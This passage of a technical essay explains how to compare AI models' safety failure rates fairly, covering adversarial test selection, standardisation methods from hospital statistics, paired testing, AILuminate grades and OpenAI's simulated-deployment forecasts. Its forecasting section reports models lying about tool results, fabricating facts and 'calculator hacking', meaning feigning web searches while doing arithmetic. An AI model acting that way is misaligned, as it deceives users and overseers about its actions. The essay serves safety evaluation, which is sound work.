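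That is still not enough when the models fail on different prompts. If the testers keep the prompts on which A failed, B's expected failure rate on them is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A\,p_B]}{\mathbb{E}[p_A]}=\mathbb{E}[p_B]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{\mathbb{E}[p_A]},$$

where the averages are over the original pool. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(p_A,p_B)$, is positive if prompts that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. For a model identical to A, it is the variance of A's failure probabilities, which is 0.04 in the example, and the formula gives $0.3+0.04/0.3=0.43$.

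Suppose B also has a failure probability of 0.1 on half the pool and 0.5 on the other half, so both models fail on 30% of the pool. If the same prompts are hard for both models, B also fails on 43% of the selected prompts. If the prompts that are hard for B are unrelated to those that are hard for A, B fails on 30% of them. If the prompts that are hard for B are the ones that are easy for A, B fails on 17%. A fails on 43% in all three cases, so B can appear safer by as much as 27 points when the models are equally safe on the pool.

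When two models' failure probabilities are equally spread out, this kind of selection can only favour the model that the testers didn't use. When the spreads differ, it can favour the model they did use. For example, if A's failure probabilities on two prompts were 0.2 and 0.4 and B's were 0 and 0.6, both models would average 30%, but selecting A's failures would give A a rate of 33% and B a rate of 40%. Testers mostly have failures from existing models, so the selection probably usually exaggerates the progress of new ones. OpenAI's set of hard conversations carries this risk because OpenAI built it around its earlier models' failures.

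### Experiments on test sets built against one model

The early evidence comes from language tests that score correct answers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used four such tests and 18 models that are small by present standards. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then trained full versions of all 18 models separately and scored them on the remaining questions.

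Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model. But almost every model fell in the rankings, usually by several places, on questions filtered with its own base model, and none rose. The researchers trained the scored versions separately, so the disadvantage can evidently carry over to another model with the same base. A company's new release may therefore be at some disadvantage on questions filtered with its predecessor.

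The rankings of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of that was probably chance, because on two of the tests the strongest filters left all the scores within a range of about ten points, where a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

Questions that people write to defeat a model have a similar effect. Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool a particular model in each round. In the two rounds aimed at the model RoBERTa-Large, most other models scored about as well as random guessing, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly worse. The researchers draw no strong conclusion from this because they had only two target models to study in tests of this type.

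TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has the same history. Its creators discarded many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions inspired by the remaining ones and did not filter the new ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The filtered questions may be harder for every model, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the gap is specific to GPT-3. Nobody can repeat the filtering to find out, because that version of GPT-3 is no longer available.

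In a more recent experiment, Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options for each item in a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Haiku picked the correct answer 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku got right in at least five of eight attempts, which left 8,128 that were supposed to be impossible to guess. He then scored Haiku and other models on these items, again without the questions. Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance because the filter had selected its wrong guesses, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

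The filter had detected something that models share, since eleven of the twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the removed items. Most of them also gained almost nothing from the options alone on the items that remained. But Haiku's results didn't indicate how GPT-5.6 would perform. A set of jailbreaks that a weak model resists could similarly mislead testers about a stronger model, although Ovcharov's experiment doesn't test this.

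Someone can also exploit these differences to change a ranking. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, while keeping their meaning. Some rewordings lowered one model's score and barely affected others, and some of these changed the models' rankings.

Selecting prompts that a model appeared to fail also selects prompts where the grader made a mistake. Phang and colleagues had labels from five people per question for two tests, and in both, filtering with stronger models left more questions on which those people disagreed. Safety tests should be especially prone to this problem because failures are rare. If a model responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its safe responses, about half of the collected "failures" are false alarms. If an ambiguous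 prompt caused the false alarm, running the model on it again may well produce another.

One remedy is to select prompts using models that aren't in the comparison. For one of its tests, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only factual questions that a group of open-weight models all failed to answer correctly. It did this to keep the selection separate from the proprietary models that the leaderboard evaluates. The evaluated models' own errors then don't affect which questions are chosen, but a model that shares a base model or much of its training data with one of the models used for selection could still be at a disadvantage.

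Testers can also take equal numbers of failures from each model they compare. If A and B tie at 30% on the pool and fail on unrelated prompts, a set made half from A's failures and half from B's gives each a rate of 37%. This restores the tie, but both rates are still too high. If the testers know each prompt's chance of selection, they can also correct the rates by reweighting. For similar reasons, Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, but they expect this to cost much more and to leave just as many disputed questions in the test.

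## Reweighting results to a common prompt mix

After choosing which features of the prompts to adjust for, analysts can recalculate each model's failure rate as if all the models had received the same mix of prompts. This is the oldest method of adjustment, and demographers call it direct standardisation. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) begins its account of the method with a dispute at the Statistical Society of London in the winter of 1843–44. Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing districts by the average age at which their residents died. The actuary Neison objected that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, and he calculated what each district's average would have been if its population had the same age distribution as the capital's.

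### Direct standardisation

The analyst divides the prompts into kinds by their recorded features, finds each model's failure rate on each kind, and averages those rates using the shares in a reference mix as weights. If $q(z)$ is the share of kind $z$ in the reference mix and $\bar Y_m(z)$ is model $m$'s failure rate on that kind, the standardised rate is

$$S_m(q)=\sum_z q(z)\,\bar Y_m(z).$$

In the two-model example, A fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of adversarial ones, and B on 2% and 30%. With B's mix as the reference, a tenth of the prompts are adversarial, so A's standardised rate is $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times20\%=2.9\%$, and B's stays at 4.8%. Other reference mixes give other figures:

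| Reference mix | Adversarial share | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's prompts | 10% | 2.9% | 4.8% | −1.9 points |
| Both models' prompts combined | 30% | 6.7% | 10.4% | −3.7 points |
| A's prompts | 50% | 10.5% | 16.0% | −5.5 points |

A is safer on every mix, but its advantage nearly triples between the first row and the last. A standardised rate therefore means little unless its publisher also states the reference mix. (Whether any one mix deserves to be the reference is a separate question.)

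Comparing hospitals' complication rates poses the same problem as comparing models' rates of unsafe responses, because hospitals treat different patients just as models are tested on different prompts. *Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights* (Keele, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2020) standardised the complication rates of 523 hospitals in three American states, using records of 621,667 general surgery patients. One hospital's rate rose from 6.7% to 16% when adjusted to the same patient mix as the others. Its patients were fairly young, typically had only one other medical condition and rarely needed urgent surgery. Another hospital's rate fell from 20.7% to 9.6%, because 60% of its operations were urgent. Across all the hospitals, the standard deviation of the complication rates fell from 5.1 to 2.7 percentage points, so differences in patients accounted for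 about 70% of the variance.

### How much of the gap comes from the prompts

A fails on 10.5% of prompts in its own mix and B fails on 4.8% in its own, a raw difference of 5.7 points. This difference can be split by changing the model first and then the prompts. Replacing B with A on B's mix lowers the failure rate from 4.8% to 2.9%, and replacing B's mix with A's then raises it to 10.5%. Counted this way, the models contribute −1.9 points and the prompts contribute 7.6.

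Changing the prompt mix first and the model second gives the same split as in the original example, with 11.2 points from the prompts and −5.5 from the models.

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because adversarial prompts hurt B more than A. Going from an ordinary prompt to an adversarial one adds 28 points to B's failure rate but only 19 to A's, so raising the adversarial share by 40 percentage points costs B 11.2 points and A 7.6. The 3.6-point discrepancy comes from changing the model and the mix together:

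$$R_A(D_A)-R_A(D_B)-R_B(D_A)+R_B(D_B)=10.5-2.9-16.0+4.8=-3.6.$$

This joint part would be zero if A's advantage were the same number of points on both kinds of prompt. Otherwise the analyst has to decide how to allocate it. The original method of the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder assigns all of it to one factor or the other, as *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a version that keeps it separate, which here would give −1.9 for the models, 11.2 for the prompts and −3.6 for the two together. Averaging the two splits gives −3.7 for the models and 9.4 for the prompts. This avoids favouring either order, but an operator who has B's traffic and is thinking of switching to A still needs the −1.9.

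Oaxaca and Blinder published their methods in 1973 to study wage gaps. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had published a similar decomposition of rates in 1955. Researchers now often combine the three names, but Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the Kitagawa and Oaxaca–Blinder methods coincide only in special circumstances. Kitagawa's method uses a separate rate for every combination of features, as the example does. The Oaxaca–Blinder method uses a regression, which usually has fewer terms. For instance, a regression with one term for jailbreaks and one for language assumes that a jailbreak adds the same amount to the failure rate in every language. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applied both methods to changes in the labour market, notes that the parts they attribute to the mix would closely correspond if the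 regression had a term for every combination.

Economists call the part of a difference between groups that is due to the mix "explained" and the rest "unexplained", according to *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017). When the groups are AI models, people want to attribute the "unexplained" part to the models, but it also includes the effect of any unrecorded differences between the prompts.

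### Weighting prompts one at a time

Sorting prompts into kinds becomes impractical when there are many features. Twelve topics, ten languages, five ranges of length and two levels of disguise already make 1,200 kinds. The analyst can instead give each response its own weight. Let $q(x)$ be the density of prompts like $x$ in the reference mix, and let $r_m(x)$ be their density among the prompts that model $m$ received. (A density is the equivalent of a share for features that vary continuously.) Each response then gets the weight

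$$w_m(x)=\frac{q(x)}{r_m(x)},$$

and the weighted average of the failures estimates the standardised rate. The weights work because $r_m(x)$ cancels:

$$\int r_m(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{r_m(x)}\,p_m(x)\,dx=\int q(x)\,p_m(x)\,dx.$$

Reweighting A's results to B's mix gives each ordinary prompt a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each adversarial prompt a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A's 5 failures on ordinary prompts then count as 9, and its 100 failures on adversarial prompts count as 20, for a total of 29 failures per thousand prompts, as before.

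When the reference mix is all the models' prompts combined, Keiding and Clayton show that reweighting is the same as inverse probability weighting, a standard tool for estimating causal effects. Each response's weight is one divided by the chance that a prompt of its kind went to the model that produced it. Model A received 500 of the 1,400 ordinary prompts and 500 of the 600 adversarial ones, so its weights are 2.8 and 1.2. Its weighted failures total 134 out of 2,000, or 6.7%.

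With real prompts, analysts have to estimate the densities from recorded features, and a small error in a very low $r_m(x)$ can make a weight very large. Keele and colleagues avoid estimating densities by choosing weights directly. Their weights bring the average of each feature at a hospital close to its average in the whole population, with a penalty for very uneven weights.

Regression offers another way to calculate a standardised rate. The analyst fits a model that predicts the failure probability $\hat p_m(x)$ from a prompt's features, applies it to every prompt in the reference mix and averages the predictions. This copes well with continuous features, but the answer is only as good as the regression. Weighting and regression can also work together:

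$$\hat S_m=\underbrace{\int q(x)\,\hat p_m(x)\,dx}_{\text{average prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_m(x_i)\,\bigl[Y_i-\hat p_m(x_i)\bigr]}_{\text{correction for the prediction's errors}}.$$

Suppose a poor regression predicts that A fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 15% of adversarial ones. On B's mix, it gives a rate of 3.3% instead of 2.9%. With the right weights, the correction for its errors is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times5=-0.4$ points, which restores 2.9%. If the regression is right, its errors average zero on each kind of prompt, so the correction also averages zero, even with the wrong weights. The combined method fails only when both the regression and the weights are wrong. For example, weights that made a fifth of the prompts adversarial instead of a tenth would turn the poor regression's 3.3% into 3.5%. Those weights without the regression would have given 4.8%.

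When Keele and colleagues added a regression to their weights, the estimates changed little for most hospitals. Several small hospitals with very low complication rates moved up substantially, because they had too few patients for the weights to match the wider population. Those hospitals' results depend heavily on the regression.

### Kinds of prompt that a model never received

Reweighting cannot recover a model's failure rate on a kind of prompt it never received. All these methods therefore need overlap, which means $r_m(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$, for every model in the comparison. If A's testers sent no Hindi prompts and the reference mix includes some, calculating the weight for Hindi prompts requires dividing by zero. A regression would still give an estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from other languages.

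*Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) shows what happens when an analyst skips the kinds of case that are missing. One hospital in its example has death rates of 20% for children, 10% for adults and 20% for elderly patients. A second hospital admits no children, and its death rates are a fifth higher than the first hospital's, at 12% for adults and 24% for elderly patients. The reference population is a quarter children, half adults and a quarter elderly patients. The first hospital's standardised rate is 15%. The second hospital's is 12%, because the missing children contribute no deaths, so its rate looks 20% lower even though it is the worse hospital. Rescaling its weights to add up to one raises its rate to 16%, but that still understates the difference between the hospitals.

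The same thing would happen to a model whose test left out a hard category. The experimental prompts that Anthropic used for Opus 4.6 left out high-yield explosives, for instance, so they can't provide a standardised rate for any reference mix that includes that category. The analyst could drop high-yield explosives from the reference mix for every model, which would make the comparison fair again but limit it to the remaining categories.

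Gaps like these are common when there are many features. Nicholl and colleagues examined about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, with more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics. Every hospital lacked some of the combinations, and the weights of those it had often added up to less than 0.8. The researchers therefore predicted each patient's risk of death from the recorded characteristics, sorted patients into bands of similar risk, and standardised using the bands. Two of the eight hospitals that ranked worst under ordinary direct standardisation with rescaled weights were not among the worst 40 under this method. Ten bands were enough, since using 25 gave almost exactly the same ranking.

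Testers could sort prompts into bands of predicted risk in the same way. However, one band may contain both jailbreaks and requests about self-harm that are equally risky on average. If model A is weak on jailbreaks and model B is weak on self-harm requests, the comparison within that band still depends on how many prompts of each type each model received.

### What reweighting costs in precision

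Uneven weights make an estimate less precise because a few responses determine most of it. Statisticians often describe the loss with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision if every response were equally variable. Moving A's 1,000 prompts from half adversarial to a tenth gives $1{,}000^2/(500\times1.8^2+500\times0.2^2)\approx610$. Moving B's 1,000 prompts the other way leaves only 360, because each of its 100 adversarial prompts has to count five times.

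Results on adversarial prompts vary more by chance, because a failure rate of 20% or 30% has a higher variance than one of 1% or 2%. Reweighting A's results to B's mix gives these prompts less weight. The standard error of A's standardised rate is then about 0.44 percentage points, lower than the 0.53 that 1,000 prompts drawn at random from B's mix would give. Reweighting B's results to A's mix gives adversarial prompts more weight, and the standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for prompts drawn at random from A's mix. Testers who expect to reweight their results should therefore include plenty of adversarial prompts, even if the reference mix has few.

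Analysts can also accept slightly worse matching in return for more precision. Keele and colleagues' method removed 82% of the estimated bias from differences in patients when it had no penalty on uneven weights, but the effective sample averaged only 194 per hospital. A small penalty raised that average to 438, and the method still removed 78.7% of the bias.

### Indirect standardisation

When a model has too few failures to give a reliable rate for each kind of prompt, analysts often use indirect standardisation. They apply standard failure rates, perhaps from many models combined, to the model's own mix of prompts. This gives the number of failures a standard model would be expected to have on those prompts. Dividing the observed failures by the expected ones gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the model did worse than the standard. Neison used this method in 1851 to study heavy drinkers.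 He counted 357 deaths, compared with the 110 expected from the general population's death rates, a ratio of 3.25.

The method needs only the total number of failures and the number of prompts of each kind. It also shows whether a single model did better or worse than the standard on the prompts it received. But problems arise when people compare the ratios of models that received different prompts.

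Suppose the standard failure rates are 1% for ordinary prompts and 20% for adversarial ones, and a model fails on 2% and 20%. If a tenth of its prompts are adversarial, it fails on 38 prompts per thousand, compared with 29 expected from the standard rates, a ratio of 1.31. If half are adversarial, it fails on 110, compared with 105 expected, a ratio of 1.05. The ratio falls because the model is worse than the standard only on ordinary prompts, which account for a smaller share of the expected failures in the second mix. A second model that fails on 1.2% of ordinary prompts and 20% of adversarial ones would have a ratio of 1.06 if a tenth of its prompts were adversarial. This is slightly worse than the first model's ratio on the even mix, although the second model is safer on ordinary prompts and equally safe on adversarial ones.

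*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals with the same death rates, 3% for urgent patients and 4% for others. The standard rates are 6% and 2%. Hospital researchers divide actual deaths by the number expected at the standard rates, then multiply by 100. The first hospital, where 20% of patients are urgent, gets a ratio of 136, while the second, where 80% are urgent, gets 61. Direct standardisation gives both hospitals the same score because it applies their death rates to the same mix of patients.

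The effect was usually much smaller in real data. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and 5.5%, and no hospital moved between ordinary and unusually good or bad results. When they did the same for patients' other illnesses, eight hospitals moved. One hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123, which dropped it from 23rd place to 57th. Nicholl and colleagues also found that their own direct method gave results very close to the English hospitals' ratios.

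These findings offer only limited reassurance about AI models, because the Dutch hospitals had fairly similar mixes of patients. At half of them, urgent patients made up between 60% and 68% of admissions. Safety tests can differ much more, with one consisting almost entirely of blunt requests and another almost entirely of jailbreaks. The ratios are safe to compare if the models were tested on the same mix of prompts, or if each model's failure rate is a constant multiple of the standard rate across all kinds of prompts. Pouw and colleagues advise checking both conditions before interpreting the ratios, and suggest comparing hospitals only with others that treat similar patients.

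Choosing the right features to adjust for can matter more than choosing between direct and indirect standardisation. Keiding and Clayton recount a study by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. National death rates by age would have led to 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts raised the expected number to 392, which made the doctors look healthy.

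### Category weights and grades in AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, uses a fixed mix of prompts and compares models with a reference. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the benchmark. Its official set has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, defamation, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. A model's overall score is the percentage of its responses that break the benchmark's rules. Every model faces the same mix, so readers can compare two models' scores without reweighting them.

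Each of the twelve categories has the same number of prompts and therefore the same weight, so an unsafe response about defamation counts as much as one about nerve gas. Suppose a reference model fails on 1% of prompts in every category, and a second model fails on 9% of weapons prompts and 0.3% of all the others. The second model's overall failure rate is 1.03%, almost the same as the reference model's. If weapons prompts carried half of the total weight, its rate would be 4.65%. Ghosh and colleagues say that they did not design the categories to assess the risk of actual harm, and the overall score doesn't estimate that risk or any service's failure rate in ordinary use.

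Under the benchmark's rules, users can leave out sexual content and specialised advice where those are harmless, which would raise each remaining category's weight to a tenth. MLCommons also grades each category separately, so buyers can look at the hazards that matter to them. They can't calculate a new overall rate from the grades alone, because two models with the same grade may have very different failure rates.

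The categories describe the prompts, so if a model responds to a defamation prompt with advice on committing fraud, the failure counts under defamation. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is one for readers who want to know what harmful content a model produces. But it is an advantage for reweighting, because a prompt's category doesn't depend on the model's response.

The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who either ask directly or try a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts an attack to a particular model, so such experts have a weight of zero, which affects the results considerably. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested became less safe when testers used jailbreaks.

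The grades depend on a reference system as well as on the prompts. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse score as the reference. A model is "Very Good" if its failure rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate, "Fair" from 1.5 up to 3 times, and "Poor" at 3 times or more. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, a failure rate of 0.1% or less.

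Dividing by the reference score resembles indirect standardisation, but it can't change the models' order because all the models and the reference answer the same prompts. It does change what a grade means as the reference improves. A model that fails on 1.2% of prompts is "Good" when the reference rate is 1%, but "Poor" once better small models bring the reference rate down to 0.4%. Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise over time.

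The ratio also depends on the grader, which for AILuminate is a group of language models. MLCommons tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Dividing by the reference removes only part of this error, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on the grades is much smaller because the grader makes the same errors on the reference. For example, if a model fails on 1% of prompts and the reference on 0.5%, a grader that catches every failure but also flags 2% of safe responses would measure rates of 2.98% and 2.49%. The ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2, and the grade would improve from "Fair" to "Good".

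Changing the prompts can also change a model's grade. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts that have become too easy or no longer distinguish between models, which by itself would make the remaining set harder. After each change, its system will check the balance of categories and the spread of difficulty, and request new prompts to fill any gaps. If the balance shifted anyway, recalculating the reference score on the new prompts wouldn't fully correct for it. For example, a model might fail on 3% of blunt requests and 20% of disguised ones, while the reference fails on 1% and 20%. If a tenth of the prompts are disguised, the model's overall failure rate is 1.62 times the reference's. If half are disguised, the ratio falls to 1.10 and the model's grade rises from "Fair" to "Good", although neither the model nor the reference has changed.

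## Giving every model the same prompts

Reweighting corrects only for features that someone recorded. Testers who haven't yet collected their results can do better by sending every prompt to every model.

The part of the raw difference that comes from the prompts depends on $D_A(x)-D_B(x)$, the gap between the shares of prompt $x$ in the two mixes. When both models receive the same list, that gap is zero for every prompt, and only the average partial effect remains. This is true even if nobody knows what makes a prompt difficult. In an earlier example, unrecorded mild and strong jailbreaks made two equally safe models look ten points apart. They would not distort the comparison here, because each model would face the same number of each kind. Overlap also holds automatically, because both models receive every prompt on the list.

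A shared list compares the models fairly only on its own mix of prompts. The size of A's lead over B would still depend on how many adversarial prompts the list contained.

### The paired difference

Let $Y_{A,i}$ and $Y_{B,i}$ equal 1 if the model fails on prompt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The paired difference is the average gap over the $n$ prompts:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_{A,i}-Y_{B,i}\right).$$

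This equals the ordinary difference between the two failure rates, so pairing doesn't change the estimate. It changes the margin of error. If the prompts are a random draw from the mix and each model gives one response to each, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{R_A(1-R_A)+R_B(1-R_B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(p_A,p_B)}{n}.$$

The covariance term would be missing if the testers had drawn $n$ separate prompts for each model. It appears because an unlucky draw of difficult prompts raises both failure rates together, and subtraction cancels much of that bad luck. The more the two models struggle with the same prompts, the more precise the comparison becomes. (If one model's hard prompts were the other's easy ones, pairing would make the estimate less precise, though it would still remove the difference in prompts.)

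Pairing can reduce the noise only slightly. On a mix of half ordinary and half adversarial prompts, A fails on 10.5% and B on 16.0%, and the covariance between their failures is 0.0133. With 1,000 prompts, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 1.51 percentage points to 1.42. Even on adversarial prompts, A fails only 20% of the time and B 30%, so most of the noise comes from random variation in individual responses, which the models don't share.

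Pairing helps much more when each model fails on a given prompt either almost always or almost never. Suppose that with greedy decoding, A fails on 105 of the 1,000 prompts and B on 160, including 90 on which both fail. The models then disagree on only 85 prompts, 15 where only A fails and 70 where only B fails, and the standard error of the difference drops to 0.91 points. Testers using separate prompts would need about 2,800 per model to match that precision.

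Collecting several responses to each prompt has a similar effect, because it averages out the random variation that the models don't share. With ten responses per prompt, the standard error in the original example is 0.47 points on shared prompts and 0.70 on separate ones. Unlimited responses would reduce these to 0.14 and 0.54. Readers can't calculate the standard error for shared prompts from a system card that gives only a separate margin of error for each model, because it also depends on how often the models failed on the same prompts.

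### Randomly assigning users to models

A company that has deployed two models can also randomly assign each user to one of them. The two groups of users will then be similar on average, even in ways the company hasn't recorded. Their prompts may diverge once the conversations begin, because people react to what a model writes. The comparison should include this difference, since replacing one model with the other would cause it.

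In the earlier example of retries, A does better than B on the same first requests, but more of its conversations include an unsafe response because more of its users try again. A test on shared first requests would show only A's advantage, while random assignment would also show the effect of the retries.

To capture such reactions, the company has to assign each user to one model instead of choosing a model for each message. Otherwise, B might receive the retries that A's refusals provoked. The trial also has to run long enough for people to learn their model's habits. Even then, a wording that works on one model can spread to people assigned to the other.

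Random assignment also takes many responses to compare rare failures precisely. Many kinds of failure occur in about 10 of every 100,000 responses. If one model's rate were 10 per 100,000 and the other's 20, the company would need about 120,000 responses from each before the gap reached twice its standard error, and more if failures cluster among a few users. The main problem is that random assignment exposes real people to the models under test, so it is a poor way to find out whether a new model is safe enough to release. It is also rarely practical for comparing different companies' models, although a business that builds its product on two companies' models could randomly assign its own customers to them.

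### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams and colleagues use a compromise between a test set and a trial on users. They pick a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, delete everything after it in the conversation, and have the unreleased model write the next response. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed set of instructions, checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as lying about the results of a tool. The researchers use the share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. After release, they run the same grader on the model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

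About 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All of the users had let OpenAI use their data. The sample leaves out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool, traffic from outside developers and any conversation with an attached file, so it provides little evidence about those uses.

The researchers compared how well the simulation and the hard conversations from OpenAI's system cards predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one release to the next. OpenAI had selected these conversations because earlier models failed on them. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard conversations in 7 (54%). Three of the hard conversations' six errors were on extremism, where every model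 had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard conversations in 7. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included the kinds of misbehaviour that the hard conversations don't cover.

For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard conversations were right in 9, both little better than chance. But changes this small, such as a rise from 11.4 to 13.7 cases per 100,000 responses, would rarely affect a decision about release.

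Forecasting the rate itself is harder than forecasting its direction. Five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4 show the range, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
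| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it were searching. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold over the releases studied.

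### A forecast that didn't beat last time's rate

The most demanding comparison was with a forecast that simply assumed each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast. They scored each forecast by how likely it made the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value near zero would have favoured the simulation).

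The scoring rule gives the most weight to large errors on common misbehaviour, so a few categories determine the average. The simulation did much better than the previous rate on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these differences almost exactly cancelled out. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. The previous rate also has an advantage when little changes, because it comes from real use and contains no simulation error. The simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9.

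OpenAI argues that the large changes are the ones that matter for a release. This is reasonable, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. By this measure, a developer who had to pick one method for all 20 forecasts would have gained nothing from running the simulation. A stronger reason to run it is that it can predict changes, which is impossible if the developer just assumes the last rate will hold. For example, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often.

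The simulation's advantage over the hard conversations is also uncertain. To turn results from the hard conversations into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour to data from just three earlier models. The simulation then scored better on 6 of the 9 kinds that both methods cover (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the forecasts based on the hard conversations after seeing the outcomes, so they don't call the result confirmatory. They registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. On the original forecasts, the simulation's advantage over the hard conversations could easily have been chance (p = 0.13).

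### Two sources of forecasting error

The simulation can go wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the test environment differs from the real service. Write $\tilde R$ for a rate measured in the simulation and $R$ for a rate in real use. The ratio of the forecast to the outcome is then

$$\frac{\tilde R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{old}})}{R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}})}=\underbrace{\frac{\tilde R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{old}})}{\tilde R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}})}}_{\text{shift in prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\tilde R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}})}{R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}})}}_{\text{test environment}}.$$

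Williams and colleagues measured the middle quantity, $\tilde R_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{new}})$, by having GPT-5.4 write new responses in conversations from the period when it was deployed. The two factors multiply, so they can cancel. If the prompts halve a forecast and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the shift in prompts would have been the only source of error, and the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem because a web search may return different results today than it did last month.

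Researchers tried one remedy on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They used a second model to generate the tools' replies, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. A third program then compared a real and a simulated ending to each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past replies from the same tools and read-only access to networks. A rate of 50% would mean that the program couldn't tell the endings apart. But the simulator and the program judging it were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might detect differences that this one missed.

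Some of the environment's error may not matter when comparing models. The simulated rate of hateful responses was 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. Both simulated rates are too low, but they correctly show which model was worse and roughly by how much. An error cancels out of the ratio of two models' rates if it affects both in the same proportion, but not if it depends on how each model uses tools.

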